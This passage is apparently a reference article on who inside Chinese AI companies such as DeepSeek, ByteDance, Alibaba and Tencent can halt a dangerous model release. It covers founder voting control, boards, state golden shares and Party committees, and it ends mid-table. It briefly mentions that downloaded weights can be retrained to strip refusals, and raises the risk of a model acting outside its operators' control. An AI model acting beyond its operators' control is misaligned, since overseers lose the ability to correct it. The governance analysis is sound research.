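# Who can halt a risky model deployment inside a Chinese AI company

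## What halting a deployment means and how a Chinese AI company is run

Chinese technology companies build large AI models and release them either as online services that run on the company's own computers or as files that anyone can download. Founders, directors, shareholders, Communist Party branches inside the companies, internal ethics committees and government agencies may all help decide what is released. Outsiders can read the laws but see little of how these groups share the decision, because meeting minutes mostly stay inside the company.

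Suppose such a company has finished a model and plans to release it next week. A late safety test shows that the model gives enough help for someone with no training to mount a cyberattack. Who at the company can stop the release?

The worry has some basis in Chinese testing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes work by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute. In November 2025 the institute reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code.

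### Kinds of halt

A halt here means any decision to refuse, delay, narrow or withdraw the release of a model. The company in the example could cancel the launch, or postpone it while engineers fix the model and test it again. Postponing costs less and is easier to agree on, but it leaves open who decides whether the fix is good enough.

A company can narrow a deployment in several ways. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026. Its options when the remaining risk is unacceptable include pausing the release, substituting another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report. A company can also limit who has access. Baidu first released its chatbot Ernie Bot by invitation only, about a month before regulators circulated draft rules for generative AI in April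 2023, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). Companies limit launches for many reasons, including computing capacity, so an invitation list does not prove that anybody found a danger.

A company's options after launch depend on how it released the model. In a hosted service, the model runs on the company's own servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The company can switch the model off, go back to an older version or block an account. It can also add guardrails, which are filters on the server that catch harmful requests or answers. If the cyberattack finding had come a week after launch instead of a week before, the company could still have acted on it, but it could not have undone any attack that users had already carried out.

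A company has less control over a model once it offers the weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, for download. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the model as they like, including for cyberattacks, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. The company can take the files off its own page, but it can't remove the copies on other people's machines. The download also doesn't include the guardrails on the company's servers, which is why DeepSeek now assesses hosted services and open weights separately, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to weaken any refusals its developer trained into it.

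So a halt on open weights has to come before the upload. It also has to be based on tests of the model without its filters, because a model that looks safe behind them may be dangerous once they are removed. For this reason, DeepSeek's policy requires open-weight candidates to be tested without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The policy also sorts models into tiers, with stricter conditions for opening the most capable. In the example, somebody should ask whether the testers attacked the model with or without its filters.

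A company can launch the hosted service and withhold the weights. This is probably the easiest halt to get agreement on inside a company, since the product still ships and earns revenue, but it does some harm to a firm whose reputation rests on openness. Webster notes that Chinese developers were still making open releases as of August 2026, although observers had speculated since DeepSeek's success in January 2025 that the government would eventually force a more closed approach.

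None of these halts stops the company from using the model itself. If the company cancels the release, the weights stay on its machines, where staff can use them to write code or help train the next model. That may be acceptable if the fear is misuse by criminals among the public, but it is much less reassuring if the fear is that an insider misuses the model, a thief copies it, or the model itself acts outside its operators' control. China's rules requiring a filing and a security assessment before launch apply to public-facing services, as Zhang and colleagues explain, so Chinese regulation leaves much of a company's internal use uncovered.

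A company can also stop earlier, during training. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Such a pause falls outside the definition of a halt given above, but it does prevent internal use of a model that does not yet exist. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025 that also covers development. A model that crosses a "red line", a level of risk the framework treats as unacceptable, can face restrictions on further development as well as on release.

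### The main developers

Nine companies matter most here. They differ in size and ownership, and several have changed status during 2026 or are trying to.

| Type | Company | Main models | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed group | Alibaba | Qwen | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong |
| Listed group | Tencent | Hunyuan | Shares trade in Hong Kong |
| Listed group | Baidu | Ernie | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong |
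| Private group | ByteDance | Doubao | Unlisted |
| Listed start-up | Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Listed start-up | MiniMax | MiniMax M series | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| Private start-up | Moonshot | Kimi | Confidential filing in Hong Kong, reported in September 2026 |
| Private start-up | StepFun | Step | About to file in Hong Kong, as of June 2026 |
| Private start-up | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Unlisted |

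ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is hard to classify because it is as large as the listed groups but has no public shareholders. The dates for Z.ai and MiniMax come from DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), which also reported in June that both companies were seeking a second listing on the mainland. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports Moonshot's filing second-hand, from the Chinese outlet LatePost. Moonshot was also considering a Shanghai listing, partly because it needs cash, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*.

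The type of company probably affects who hears about a bad test result. In a group the size of Tencent, a model is one product among many, and someone several levels below the board may well make the release decision. In a start-up, the model is the whole business, so the founder is likely to know the planned release date, and a month's delay just before a share sale could be very expensive.

### Who decides in a Chinese company

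The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), in force since July 2024, sets out a company's governing bodies, but it covers only companies established in China. Chinese technology groups have commonly placed an overseas holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, above their Chinese operating companies, and the law of the place where the holding company is established governs its board. Some start-ups are now giving up this arrangement. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure and became a Chinese joint-stock company in April 2026, according to 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), and The Information describes a similar overhaul at Moonshot.

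Shareholders are the highest authority in the company. Their meeting elects and replaces the directors and can amend the articles of association, the company's constitution. The meeting's statutory powers do not include day-to-day business, but the articles can give it additional powers. A company could therefore in principle require a shareholder vote before it publicly releases the weights of a dangerous model.

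The board of directors decides the company's business plans, sets up its internal departments and appoints or dismisses the general manager, whom the statute calls the "manager" and most companies call the chief executive. Each director has one vote, and a resolution needs the votes of more than half of all directors, including those who are absent, so a board of seven needs four votes. If the company's rules require board approval for a release, four of the seven directors can stop it by withholding their votes. If the rules let the manager release models without board approval, four directors must vote for a halt. A small company may have a single director instead of a board, and that director may also be the manager.

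The general manager is most likely to handle the release, but the statute barely defines a manager's powers. The 2023 revision removed the old list of statutory powers, as the lawyers 马 and 肖 note in *新公司法对公司治理结构的调整*, and a manager now has whatever powers the articles or the board confer. Whether a general manager can block a launch alone therefore depends on each company's internal documents, which are seldom public in full.

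Every company also has a legal representative, a director or manager whose acts in the company's name bind the company. The company cannot enforce internal limits on this person's powers against an outsider who dealt in good faith. If the legal representative signs a contract to supply the model to a customer who does not know about an internal halt, the contract binds the company, and continuing the halt could breach it.

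Many companies also have supervisors, or an audit committee of directors that does the same job. Supervisors may attend board meetings, investigate anything abnormal and demand reports from directors and executives, who must answer truthfully. They may also require an executive to correct conduct that damages the company's interests, propose a dismissal or bring a lawsuit. They cannot take over the release decision themselves, so on paper they could readily find out about the cyberattack test but would struggle to act on it by next week.

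A company may also have an actual controller, whom the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* defines as anyone able to exert actual control over a company through investment, agreements or other arrangements. This person need not hold any post. In a start-up, the founder may be the actual controller through voting control. An actual controller who runs the company's affairs without being a director owes it the same duties of loyalty and care as a director, and one who instructs a director or executive to harm the company or its shareholders shares the liability. Because the duties of loyalty and care are owed to the company, a release that endangers outsiders but makes the company money does not obviously breach them.

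The statutory timetable also favours whoever is already in charge. In a joint-stock company, a third of the directors, or the supervisors, can call for an extra board meeting, but the chairman has ten days to hold it. An extra shareholders' meeting needs fifteen days' notice. If release is a week away, both meetings could lawfully take place after the weights are out. Unless the company has already adopted a special rule, only the manager, a chairman willing to call the board at once, or an actual controller who intervenes by phone can act in time.

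### Five conditions for a credible halt

Holding an office is thus a poor guide to whether someone could stop the release. This reference uses its own test throughout, which does not come from Chinese law or company policy. A credible halt needs someone, or a few people acting together, with information, authority, independence, means and durability. The test deliberately leaves out willingness, so a founder who could stop the release but prefers to beat a rival to market still meets it. 刘 makes the related point that companies' voluntary safety promises are still unproven where safety and commercial interest conflict.

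*Information* means seeing the test results before the decision, in enough detail to judge them. The engineer who ran the cyberattack test has it. A director who is told only "safety evaluation complete" lacks it, as does a supervisor who has the right to ask for the results but doesn't know they exist.

*Authority* is the right to decide, whether it comes from statute, the articles of association or a delegation by the board. A right to object is weaker. A director of a joint-stock company who votes against an unlawful resolution and has the objection recorded in the minutes may escape liability for the resulting loss, but the objection does not stop the resolution from passing.

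*Independence* means being able to refuse without severe personal consequences. Few people in a company have much of it. The board can dismiss the manager, and the shareholders' meeting can remove a director with immediate effect, though the director is owed compensation if there was no good reason. Employees who sit on an internal committee depend for their pay and promotion on managers who may want the launch. Independence is a matter of degree, and it is the hardest of the five conditions to judge from outside.

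*Means* are the technical ability to halt a deployment. Someone holds the passwords to the account where the company publishes its weights, and someone can take a model off the servers. An order to halt works only if it reaches these people and they obey it. They could probably stall a release for an afternoon without any authority.

*Durability* is whether the halt stays in force. A manager's refusal lasts until the board overrules it or appoints another manager. A halt is more durable if a second body must agree before anyone lifts it, or if the model must first pass a new test. A company that lifts a halt too early can switch off a hosted model, but it cannot recall open weights, so a halt on releasing them has to withstand repeated pressure until the danger has gone.

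## Founders, boards and state shareholders

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, comes close to meeting all five conditions alone. He directs almost all the votes in the company, although outside investors put in well over 100 billion yuan during 2026. Votes are spread more widely at other developers. At several large groups, a state investor holds a small stake in a subsidiary and, it seems, a seat on its board.

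Shareholders can use their votes to influence a release only indirectly, by replacing the people who approve it or changing the company's articles. A shareholder with few votes can do neither, however much money it has invested.

### DeepSeek's shareholders

The company behind DeepSeek is a limited liability company in Hangzhou with five registered shareholders. Their stakes last changed on 17 November 2026, according to registry data in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

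| Registered shareholder | Stake | Who directs its votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership that predates the outside investors | 49.7020% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng, in person | 25.6041% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round investors' partnership | 17.2650% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round investors' partnership | 7.0364% | Liang |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.3925% | The fund |

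The stakes are public, but the last column is inferred from who runs each partnership. By default, shareholders in a limited liability company vote in proportion to the capital they have subscribed, but the articles of association can set a different rule. If DeepSeek follows the default, Liang directs about 99.6% of the votes.

The investors in both rounds came in as limited partners, who contribute money and share the profits but take no part in management. A small company called Hangzhou Chengce runs both partnerships as general partner, and Liang owns 99% of it, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*. Tencent therefore belongs to two partnerships that own shares in DeepSeek but is not a shareholder itself, and Chengce decides how those partnerships cast their shareholder votes.

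Chengce still runs the Chengyan partnership with hardly any money of its own. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that Chengce's share fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the second-round investors joined.

DeepSeek's first outside round, in June 2026, raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang personally supplied about 20 billion of that, Tencent about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Outside investors got a share of the profits but no votes, agreed not to sell for five years and did not expect board seats, according to a report by The Information, based on two people with knowledge of the deal and relayed in 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). Liang had prepared for the round by raising the founder's direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿*, an opinion column. Changing the company's articles takes two thirds of the votes, so a holder of more than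 a third can block any change. Later dilution has cut the direct stake to 25.6%, so Liang now needs the votes of at least one of the partnerships to block a change.

The second round closed in October at a reported 105.5 billion yuan, about twice the original target. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount, and the registry filing does not give it, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Thirty-one investors joined Chengyan. Tencent and CATL's funds each supplied about 9.6% of its capital, and China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities about 7.7% each. 郑 reports that these investors have no votes either.

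Tencent develops a competing model and has now invested about 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek without gaining a vote on anything DeepSeek does. Some investors asked for better terms through fund managers and were mostly told there was no room to negotiate, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. DeepSeek also screened the investors, rejected at least one, and gave those it accepted relatively little material about the company.

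Liang's economic stake has fallen much faster than Liang's share of the votes. DoNews put the founder's combined direct and indirect interest at 84.29% around the time of the first funding round. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that it was about 67.42% after the second. Over the same two rounds, Liang gave up control of only the 0.39% that belongs to the state fund.

### The state's money and the state's votes

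The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, mostly from the state's latest semiconductor fund. It is the only outside investor in DeepSeek with voting rights. The main evidence is The Information's report that the fund was the sole exception to the no-votes arrangement. According to the report, it invested 1 billion yuan directly in the company and did not have to accept the five-year lock-up. 郑 also treats the fund as an exception. The registry is consistent with this account because it lists the fund under its own name, and a registered shareholder has voting rights unless the articles of association remove them.

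It is less clear whether the fund has a board seat. In 金融界's account, The Information's sources listed the fund's privileges as direct investment, voting rights and exemption from the lock-up, and did not mention a seat. DoNews's wording allows for a seat but names no director.

The fund held 0.28% after the first round, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). It invested another 1 billion yuan in the second round, which raised its stake to 0.39%. Without that investment, dilution would have cut the stake to about 0.23%.

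Other state investors joined in the second round, including some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. By its breakdown, state investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life.

It would be easy to read this as the state acquiring a quarter of DeepSeek, but the arithmetic gives a much smaller figure:

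- 27% of 105.5 billion yuan is about 28.5 billion. The fund supplied 1 billion of that directly. The other 27.5 billion or so came from investors without votes.
- The second round created new capital equal to about 17.4% of the company. If everyone paid the same price, state investors' 27% of the round bought about 4.7% of DeepSeek.
- With the fund's first-round stake added, state investors have an economic interest of roughly 5% and less than 0.4% of the votes.

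The state's share of control is small because the round covered only a small part of the company and nearly all the state money in it came without votes. Even if Liang gave every state investor its votes, together they would hold about 5% of the votes. According to 杨, at least one state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through the kind of vehicle used in the round.

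With 0.39%, the fund cannot call a shareholders' meeting, which under the Company Law takes a tenth of the votes, and it cannot carry or block a resolution. Like any shareholder in a limited liability company, it has the right to read and copy the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the resolutions of the board. It could therefore find out if the board had formally resolved to release a model despite a bad result on a cyberattack test, but if Liang or a manager had decided informally, there would be no resolution to read.

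The fund also has a small power to delay a release, but only if the release needs a shareholders' decision. Shareholders in a limited liability company can decide in writing without a meeting only if all of them sign. If the fund refused to sign, DeepSeek would have to hold a meeting with the usual notice, though Liang would still win the vote.

Besides these powers, which come with its shares, the fund may have others by contract, such as a right to approve certain decisions. Investors in start-ups often negotiate such rights. DeepSeek and the fund have not published their agreement, so outsiders cannot rule this out.

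Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) describes Liang as chief executive, but 东方财富网's *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* (2026) names Pei Tian as the company's registered legal representative. Liang controls enough votes to have Pei replaced, so this arrangement complicates his position but probably doesn't limit his power.

A stock market listing would change more. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare one on Shanghai's STAR Market, and 刘 relays talk of a prospectus by the end of 2026 and trading in 2027. DeepSeek would first have to become a joint-stock company, and once listed, at least a third of its directors would have to be independent. It would also have to describe who controls it and publish its articles of association, which outsiders can't read now. Liang could still hold most of the votes.

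### Boards at the listed companies

Z.ai is a mainland joint-stock company listed in Hong Kong, so the Company Law applies to it directly and its board appoints the general manager. None of its founders owns a majority of the shares, so a founder would need other people's support to push through a dangerous release or to stop one that the rest of the board wanted.

MiniMax, whose parent company is in the Cayman Islands, listed with weighted voting rights, which give certain shares extra votes. Hong Kong's listing rules allow up to ten votes per share. In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, a founder with 20 ten-vote shares would have 200 votes and the other shareholders, with one vote per share, would have 80, giving the founder 71% of the vote. That founder could choose most of the board, which appoints the chief executive.

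The rules make an exception when shareholders appoint or remove an independent director, giving every share one vote. In the example, the founder's share of the votes falls from 71% to 20%. A founder who wanted to remove an independent director for opposing a launch would therefore have to persuade other shareholders, an obstacle Liang does not face at DeepSeek.

At Alibaba, a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership can nominate a simple majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting. The board appoints the chief executive. Most of the directors who would review a manager's decision to release a model may therefore have been nominated by that manager's colleagues.

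Tencent has no weighted votes or nominating partnership, and its board appoints the chief executive. Its founder, Ma Huateng, holds less than a tenth of the shares but is both chairman and chief executive. He is therefore responsible both for a launch and for calling an urgent board meeting about it.

Hong Kong's listing rules do not give any board committee the job of checking AI models. A listed company must have audit, remuneration and nomination committees, and a company with weighted voting must also have a corporate governance committee. The audit committee comes closest to this role because it normally oversees risk management and internal controls as well as the accounts. Its members must all be non-executive directors, which helps their independence, but the only expertise the rules require is in accounting or finance. Alibaba's board also has a sustainability committee, which might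 conceivably receive a bad test result because the group's sustainability reporting covers responsible technology.

A board can write model safety into a committee's remit. Hong Kong companies have to publish those remits, so anyone can check whether a company has done this. A useful remit would give the committee the power to withhold approval before a release. A committee that only reviews AI risk once a year could fulfil its remit and still learn about the cyberattack test months after the weights were released.

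### Golden shares

The state has influence in several of the large groups through golden shares, officially "special management shares", which are small state holdings with special rights attached. According to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), Xi Jinping encouraged the idea in 2013, and in May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, ordered online news services to adopt it. Sayari sells corporate data, and its report combines registry records with accounts from the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

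The arrangement usually works as follows.

1. The buyer is a small company that belongs, wholly or partly, to a state fund. In most of the known cases it is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC controls.
2. The buyer takes about 1% of a subsidiary inside China. It does not buy into the parent company whose shares trade abroad.
3. The subsidiary appoints a new director, often someone with a background at the regulator or in state media.
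4. The subsidiary's articles give the director or the state holder rights that 1% would not normally carry.

ByteDance is the best documented case. In April 2021 a company part-owned by the CAC's investment arm bought 1% of Beijing Douyin Information Service, a ByteDance subsidiary formerly called Beijing ByteDance Technology. The subsidiary then appointed Wu Shugang as a director, alongside ByteDance's Party secretary, Zhang Fuping. Wu had monitored online commentary for the CAC. The company's charter, as described by the *Financial Times* and quoted by Sayari, gives Wu a say over "business strategy and investment plans", mergers and acquisitions, and the allocation of profit. Wu also votes on the group's top three executives and their pay.

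These rights are broad, but "a say" and "a vote" may be less than a veto. Sayari writes that golden shares can bring outright veto power, but the charter passage it quotes does not explicitly grant one. The other directors can overrule Wu if the board decides by majority and Wu has one vote, but Wu can block any matter on which the articles require unanimity. It is unclear from the quoted passage which rule applies. The vote on executives could matter as much as any veto, because a chief executive will probably listen to a director who helps decide whether to keep them.

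In January 2023, a company owned by the CAC's fund took a 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary, Guangzhou Antler (广州鹿角). According to the *Financial Times*, whose account Sayari follows, the purpose was to tighten control of content at the video service Youku and the browser company UCWeb. The subsidiary added a director with the same name as a mid-level CAC official, Zhou Mo. They may be different people, so this is weaker evidence than the record for Wu. In October 2023, the fund also bought a stake in a Tencent subsidiary, Shenzhen Yayue Technology.

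The rights seem to vary by company. The video platform Kuaishou sold 1% of a subsidiary to Beijing's state broadcaster in 2022, and Kuaishou said the broadcaster had no veto over its business, according to Reuters. The director at Alibaba therefore may not have the same powers as Wu at ByteDance.

### Whether a golden share reaches a model release

Suppose ByteDance were the company with the bad cyberattack test. Could Wu stop the launch?

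The argument that a golden share covers a release of model weights rests mostly on the words "business strategy". Giving away the weights of a company's best model is a strategic decision in the ordinary sense, and a director with a say over strategy could demand to discuss it. A chatbot also produces text for the public, which is close to the content that golden shares were meant to control. The state's interest in ByteDance may have gone beyond content from the start. Sayari cites media reports that the CAC bought its stake in response to the Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok, to keep control of TikTok's algorithm. If this is right, the authorities have already treated a golden share as a way to influence where valuable software goes, and a release of weights raises much the same issue.

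Wu's rights apply to one subsidiary. If another company in the group owns the model, runs the service or uploads the weights, the decision may never come before Wu's board. The problem is clearer at Alibaba, where the reported purpose of the stake concerned a video service and a browser. Sayari describes no right over Qwen or the cloud business.

A second difficulty is that someone who has spent a career monitoring online commentary would recognise a politically sensitive answer at once, but might not see the danger in a test showing that a model writes working attack code. A model could pass every content check and still write such code.

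The last limit is timing. A director can act at a board meeting or when a document needs approval, but model releases are frequent, and a company may treat most of them as product decisions that never reach the board. None of the uses that Sayari describes in its February 2024 report involved blocking the launch of an AI model, though the report predates most current models.

A golden share probably gives the state a reliable way to raise an objection but a much less reliable way to enforce it. Much of its influence is likely informal. A manager who hears a concern from a director with ties to the CAC has to consider that the CAC also decides whether the company's services may operate. In that case the pressure comes from the CAC's regulatory power, and the 1% stake mainly provides someone inside the company to convey the concern.

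The state AI fund's stake in DeepSeek resembles a golden share in some respects. Sayari suggests three signs of a golden share: a holding of around 1%, a state owner further up the chain, and a new director with ties to a regulator or state media. The DeepSeek stake has the first two, and there is no report of the third. The buyer is also different, since the CAC's fund invests on behalf of a content regulator while the AI fund exists to build up an industry. Unless DeepSeek's articles of association give the fund special rights, its holding is an ordinary minority stake, though a direct one.

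### What state investors might want

Whether state shareholders would want to stop a release is a separate question from what they can do, and it has two plausible answers.

State shareholders could arguably act as a check on risky deployments. They answer to people who would be blamed if a Chinese model helped criminals attack Chinese hospitals or banks, and they have less reason than a founder to care about releasing a model a week before a rival. The AI fund took a direct stake with votes, although it could have earned the same return by joining the other investors in the partnership. Someone apparently valued those votes, even if there were too few to decide an outcome.

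State investors may instead want what other investors want, plus a strong national industry. The AI fund's purpose is industrial. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services and could offer DeepSeek's models to their customers. 杨 reports that industrial investors in the round mostly wanted cooperation on technology and products, while financial investors looked at the valuation and expected return. A delayed release would hurt all of these interests. State shareholders might even press for a faster launch if they thought American companies were pulling ahead.

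The second reading seems to fit the shareholders in DeepSeek's second round better. Nothing in the reported terms concerns safety, and investors who accept having no votes and little information do not appear to intend to supervise releases. The first reading fits the CAC's golden shares better, since the CAC bought them to exercise control, though mainly over content. "The state" here is several bodies with different jobs, so there is no reason to expect a telecoms company and an internet regulator to react to a test result in the same way.

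State shareholders might also favour halting a release for reasons unrelated to public safety. An investor who cares about national advantage could object to publishing a leading model's weights because foreign competitors would get them too. Keeping the weights private would help limit misuse by outsiders, but the investor would drop the objection once openness looked advantageous again, even if the model were no safer.

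### Testing the founder, the board and the state holder

Liang has clear *authority* from the chief executive's job and the votes behind it. Liang also has about as much *independence* inside the company as possible, since nobody there can dismiss the founder and the outside investors cannot vote. Liang should have the *means* to halt a deployment, provided that the staff who control the servers and the download page obey. Liang probably also gets the necessary *information*, but this is unproven. According to a source Jiang quotes, Liang told investors that DeepSeek is interested only in doing whatever makes its models more intelligent. Staff who hear that may report capability results to Liang sooner than bad safety results.

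Founder control does not ensure that a decision to halt a release will last. At DeepSeek, Liang can stop a release and allow it a few days later, and no shareholder or director can insist on a new test first. A founder's votes protect either decision. An engineer at DeepSeek who thinks a model is too dangerous has to convince Liang, and has no higher body to turn to if he disagrees. DeepSeek has an ethics committee, but it works in a company where Liang can replace every director.

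A board's decision to stop a release is more lasting, because once directors have formally voted for it, a majority has to vote again to allow the release. The board also has the authority to do this, if it chooses to use it. Its weak point is information, since directors of a large group see what managers show them, and the Hong Kong rules do not require anyone to send them model evaluations. Directors have little independence where a founder's votes decide who gets a seat, but an independent director whom the founder cannot remove alone has more. The board also has to act through the chief executive. At Tencent or Alibaba, a board could probably keep a model off the market for months if it learned of the problem in time, but it might well not hear about the release until it was in the news.

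State holders are independent of the company's management, though not of the state. Wu's pay and career presumably do not depend on the success of ByteDance's next model. State holders are weak on the other conditions. The AI fund can read DeepSeek's board resolutions, but it has no evident right to see test results and too few votes to decide anything. Wu has more authority, but it may not cover model releases. None of them has the passwords to the company's systems. If a state holder did obtain a halt, it could last a long time, because few Chinese executives would want to reverse it openly, but only while officials outside the company still wanted it.

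## Party committees inside private AI companies

A Communist Party committee in a private Chinese company has no legal power of its own to stop the release of a model. It may still have influence, because its members often hold management jobs and it answers to Party bodies outside the company. There appears to be no public case of a Party committee stopping a model on safety grounds.

### What a Party organisation is

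A Party organisation is the Party's unit inside a workplace, and its members are mostly the company's own employees. The Party constitution, in the English text published by China Daily (2023), requires one in any enterprise with three or more full Party members (Article 30). This threshold is so low that all nine main developers are probably required to have one.

A small Party unit is called a branch, and a large company usually has a committee with several branches under it. Party members at the company elect the committee for three to five years. The Party organisation one level up must approve the choice of secretary, who leads the committee (Article 31). For a private company, this higher organisation is typically local, such as the Party committee of a district or an industrial park. It may also replace the committee's leaders between elections if it thinks this necessary (Article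 13).

The company's Party organisation reports on its work to the level above and asks for instructions (Article 10). It can ask the higher body to change a decision it thinks unsuitable, but if that body insists, it must comply and not disagree publicly (Article 16). Individual members must also follow their organisation's decisions, so a committee has more authority over a chief executive who belongs to the Party than over one who does not.

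Estimates of the share of private companies with a Party organisation differ widely. A nationwide tracking survey reported by Sixth Tone found that the share with a branch rose from 27% in 2002 to 48% in 2018, while another estimate puts it at 73% in 2017. The estimates may differ because they counted different companies. Among the 500 largest private companies, 92% had a Party organisation by 2020, which is a better guide to Tencent or ByteDance.

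### State-owned and private companies

A Party organisation's powers depend on who owns the company. Under Article 33 of the Party constitution, Party committees in state-owned enterprises are to "discuss and decide on major issues of their enterprise". Article 170 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* likewise gives the Party organisation in a state-invested company a leading role and has it discuss significant matters of operation and management.

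Boards of state-owned companies must refer major issues to the Party organisation before deciding, and the same person is supposed to be both chairman and Party secretary. *Corporate Governance with Chinese Characteristics*, which draws on official documents and interviews with managers and officials, finds that the Party has consolidated its dominance over decisions and appointments in these companies. If a state-owned company such as China Mobile planned to publish the weights of a dangerous model, its Party committee could consider the plan before the board voted.

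A different paragraph of Article 33 covers private companies. Their Party organisations carry out Party policy, "guide and oversee their enterprises' observance of state laws and regulations", lead the trade union, protect the lawful interests of all parties and promote the company's healthy development. The paragraph does not mention deciding on major business issues.

Article 18 of the Company Law adds only that a company must provide "necessary conditions" for Party activities. Article 170 does not apply to private companies, because Article 168 limits their chapter to companies that the state wholly owns or controls. None of the nine developers appears to be one. The state has far too few votes at DeepSeek to control it, and a golden share in a subsidiary also falls far short of control.

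The duty to oversee compliance gives a Party committee good grounds to object if a company is about to break the law, for example by opening a chatbot to the public before the required security assessment. The committee has weaker grounds if the release is dangerous but lawful, as it could be in the cyberattack example. Article 33 gives the committee no veto, even over an unlawful launch.

The Party organisation could also act through the company's trade union, which it leads. Article 17 of the Company Law requires a company to ask for its union's opinion before deciding a major issue in its business operations. In principle, a Party secretary could use this to demand that the company consult the union before publishing the weights of its best model. But the company would not have to follow the union's opinion, and it could argue that a model release is an ordinary product decision rather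 than a major issue.

The rules of 2025 put more emphasis on Party leadership but seem to keep the distinction between state-owned and private companies:

- The Private Economy Promotion Law took effect on 20 May 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025). Its Article 2, as quoted by The Diplomat (2025), requires efforts to promote the private economy to "adhere to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party".
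- Six days later, the central Party and government offices published a guideline on corporate governance. Its 19 measures include reinforcing the Party's leadership, according to Xinhua's *China releases guideline to improve modern corporate systems with Chinese features* (2025). A professor quoted by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, said that the guideline sets different requirements for state-owned and private enterprises.
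- In September, Shanghai adopted its own rules. Article 6 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Private Sector Promotion* (2025) tells private companies and the people who run them to uphold Party leadership and accept supervision by the government and society.

None of these passages gives a Party committee a vote on a product, and there appears to be no public rule from 2026 that does.

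A company can give its Party organisation more power in its articles of association. By 2018, 5% of listed private companies had written the Party into their articles, and by 2022 almost half had. About 82% of these companies used standard wording based on the Company Law, and the rest went further. Several AI developers are now considering mainland listings, so they may come under pressure to add a Party clause. Readers can check their prospectuses to see whether the clause merely allows Party activities or requires the board to consult the Party organisation before major decisions.

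### How a Party committee could still affect a release

The best-documented channel for Party influence is a Party official who also holds a company post. ByteDance's Party secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also its editor-in-chief as of February 2024, according to Sayari. An editor-in-chief can presumably hold back content without invoking the Party. Such overlap is common. At 58.4% of private listed companies, at least one member of the Party organisation is also a director, a supervisor or a senior manager. Nothing public shows that Zhang had a say in a model release, so it is only an inference that people in these dual roles can influence one.

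Party committees also take part in content review. Direct evidence of this comes from NetEase, a large internet company that set up a team around the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022 to check that its news content followed the Party's guidelines. The team worked under the Party committee's guidance and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. A committee could plausibly review a chatbot's political answers in the same way, though probably not its ability to write code for cyberattacks.

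Reports to higher Party bodies could matter more, but there is little evidence for this. The Party constitution requires the reports, and a district Party committee that learned of a dangerous model could alert a regulator or call the chief executive. Outsiders don't know whether any company's Party organisation has ever reported a model evaluation. The committee might not want a delay, since local officials usually want local companies to succeed.

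A Party committee may also influence careers. At NetEase and at CVTE, an electronics manufacturer, the head of human resources has sat on the committee. The Party can also discipline its members, with penalties that range from a warning to expulsion from the Party but do not include dismissal from a company job. An ambitious engineer who belongs to the Party would probably take a Party secretary's concern seriously. For the same reason, the engineer might keep quiet about a bad test result if the secretary were keen on the launch.

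### Inside four private companies

The facts about NetEase and CVTE come from interviews in September 2023, when researchers visited four private companies in Guangdong province and spoke to a manager or Party secretary at each.

| Company | Staff | Party members | Party secretary's other job |
|---|---|---|---|
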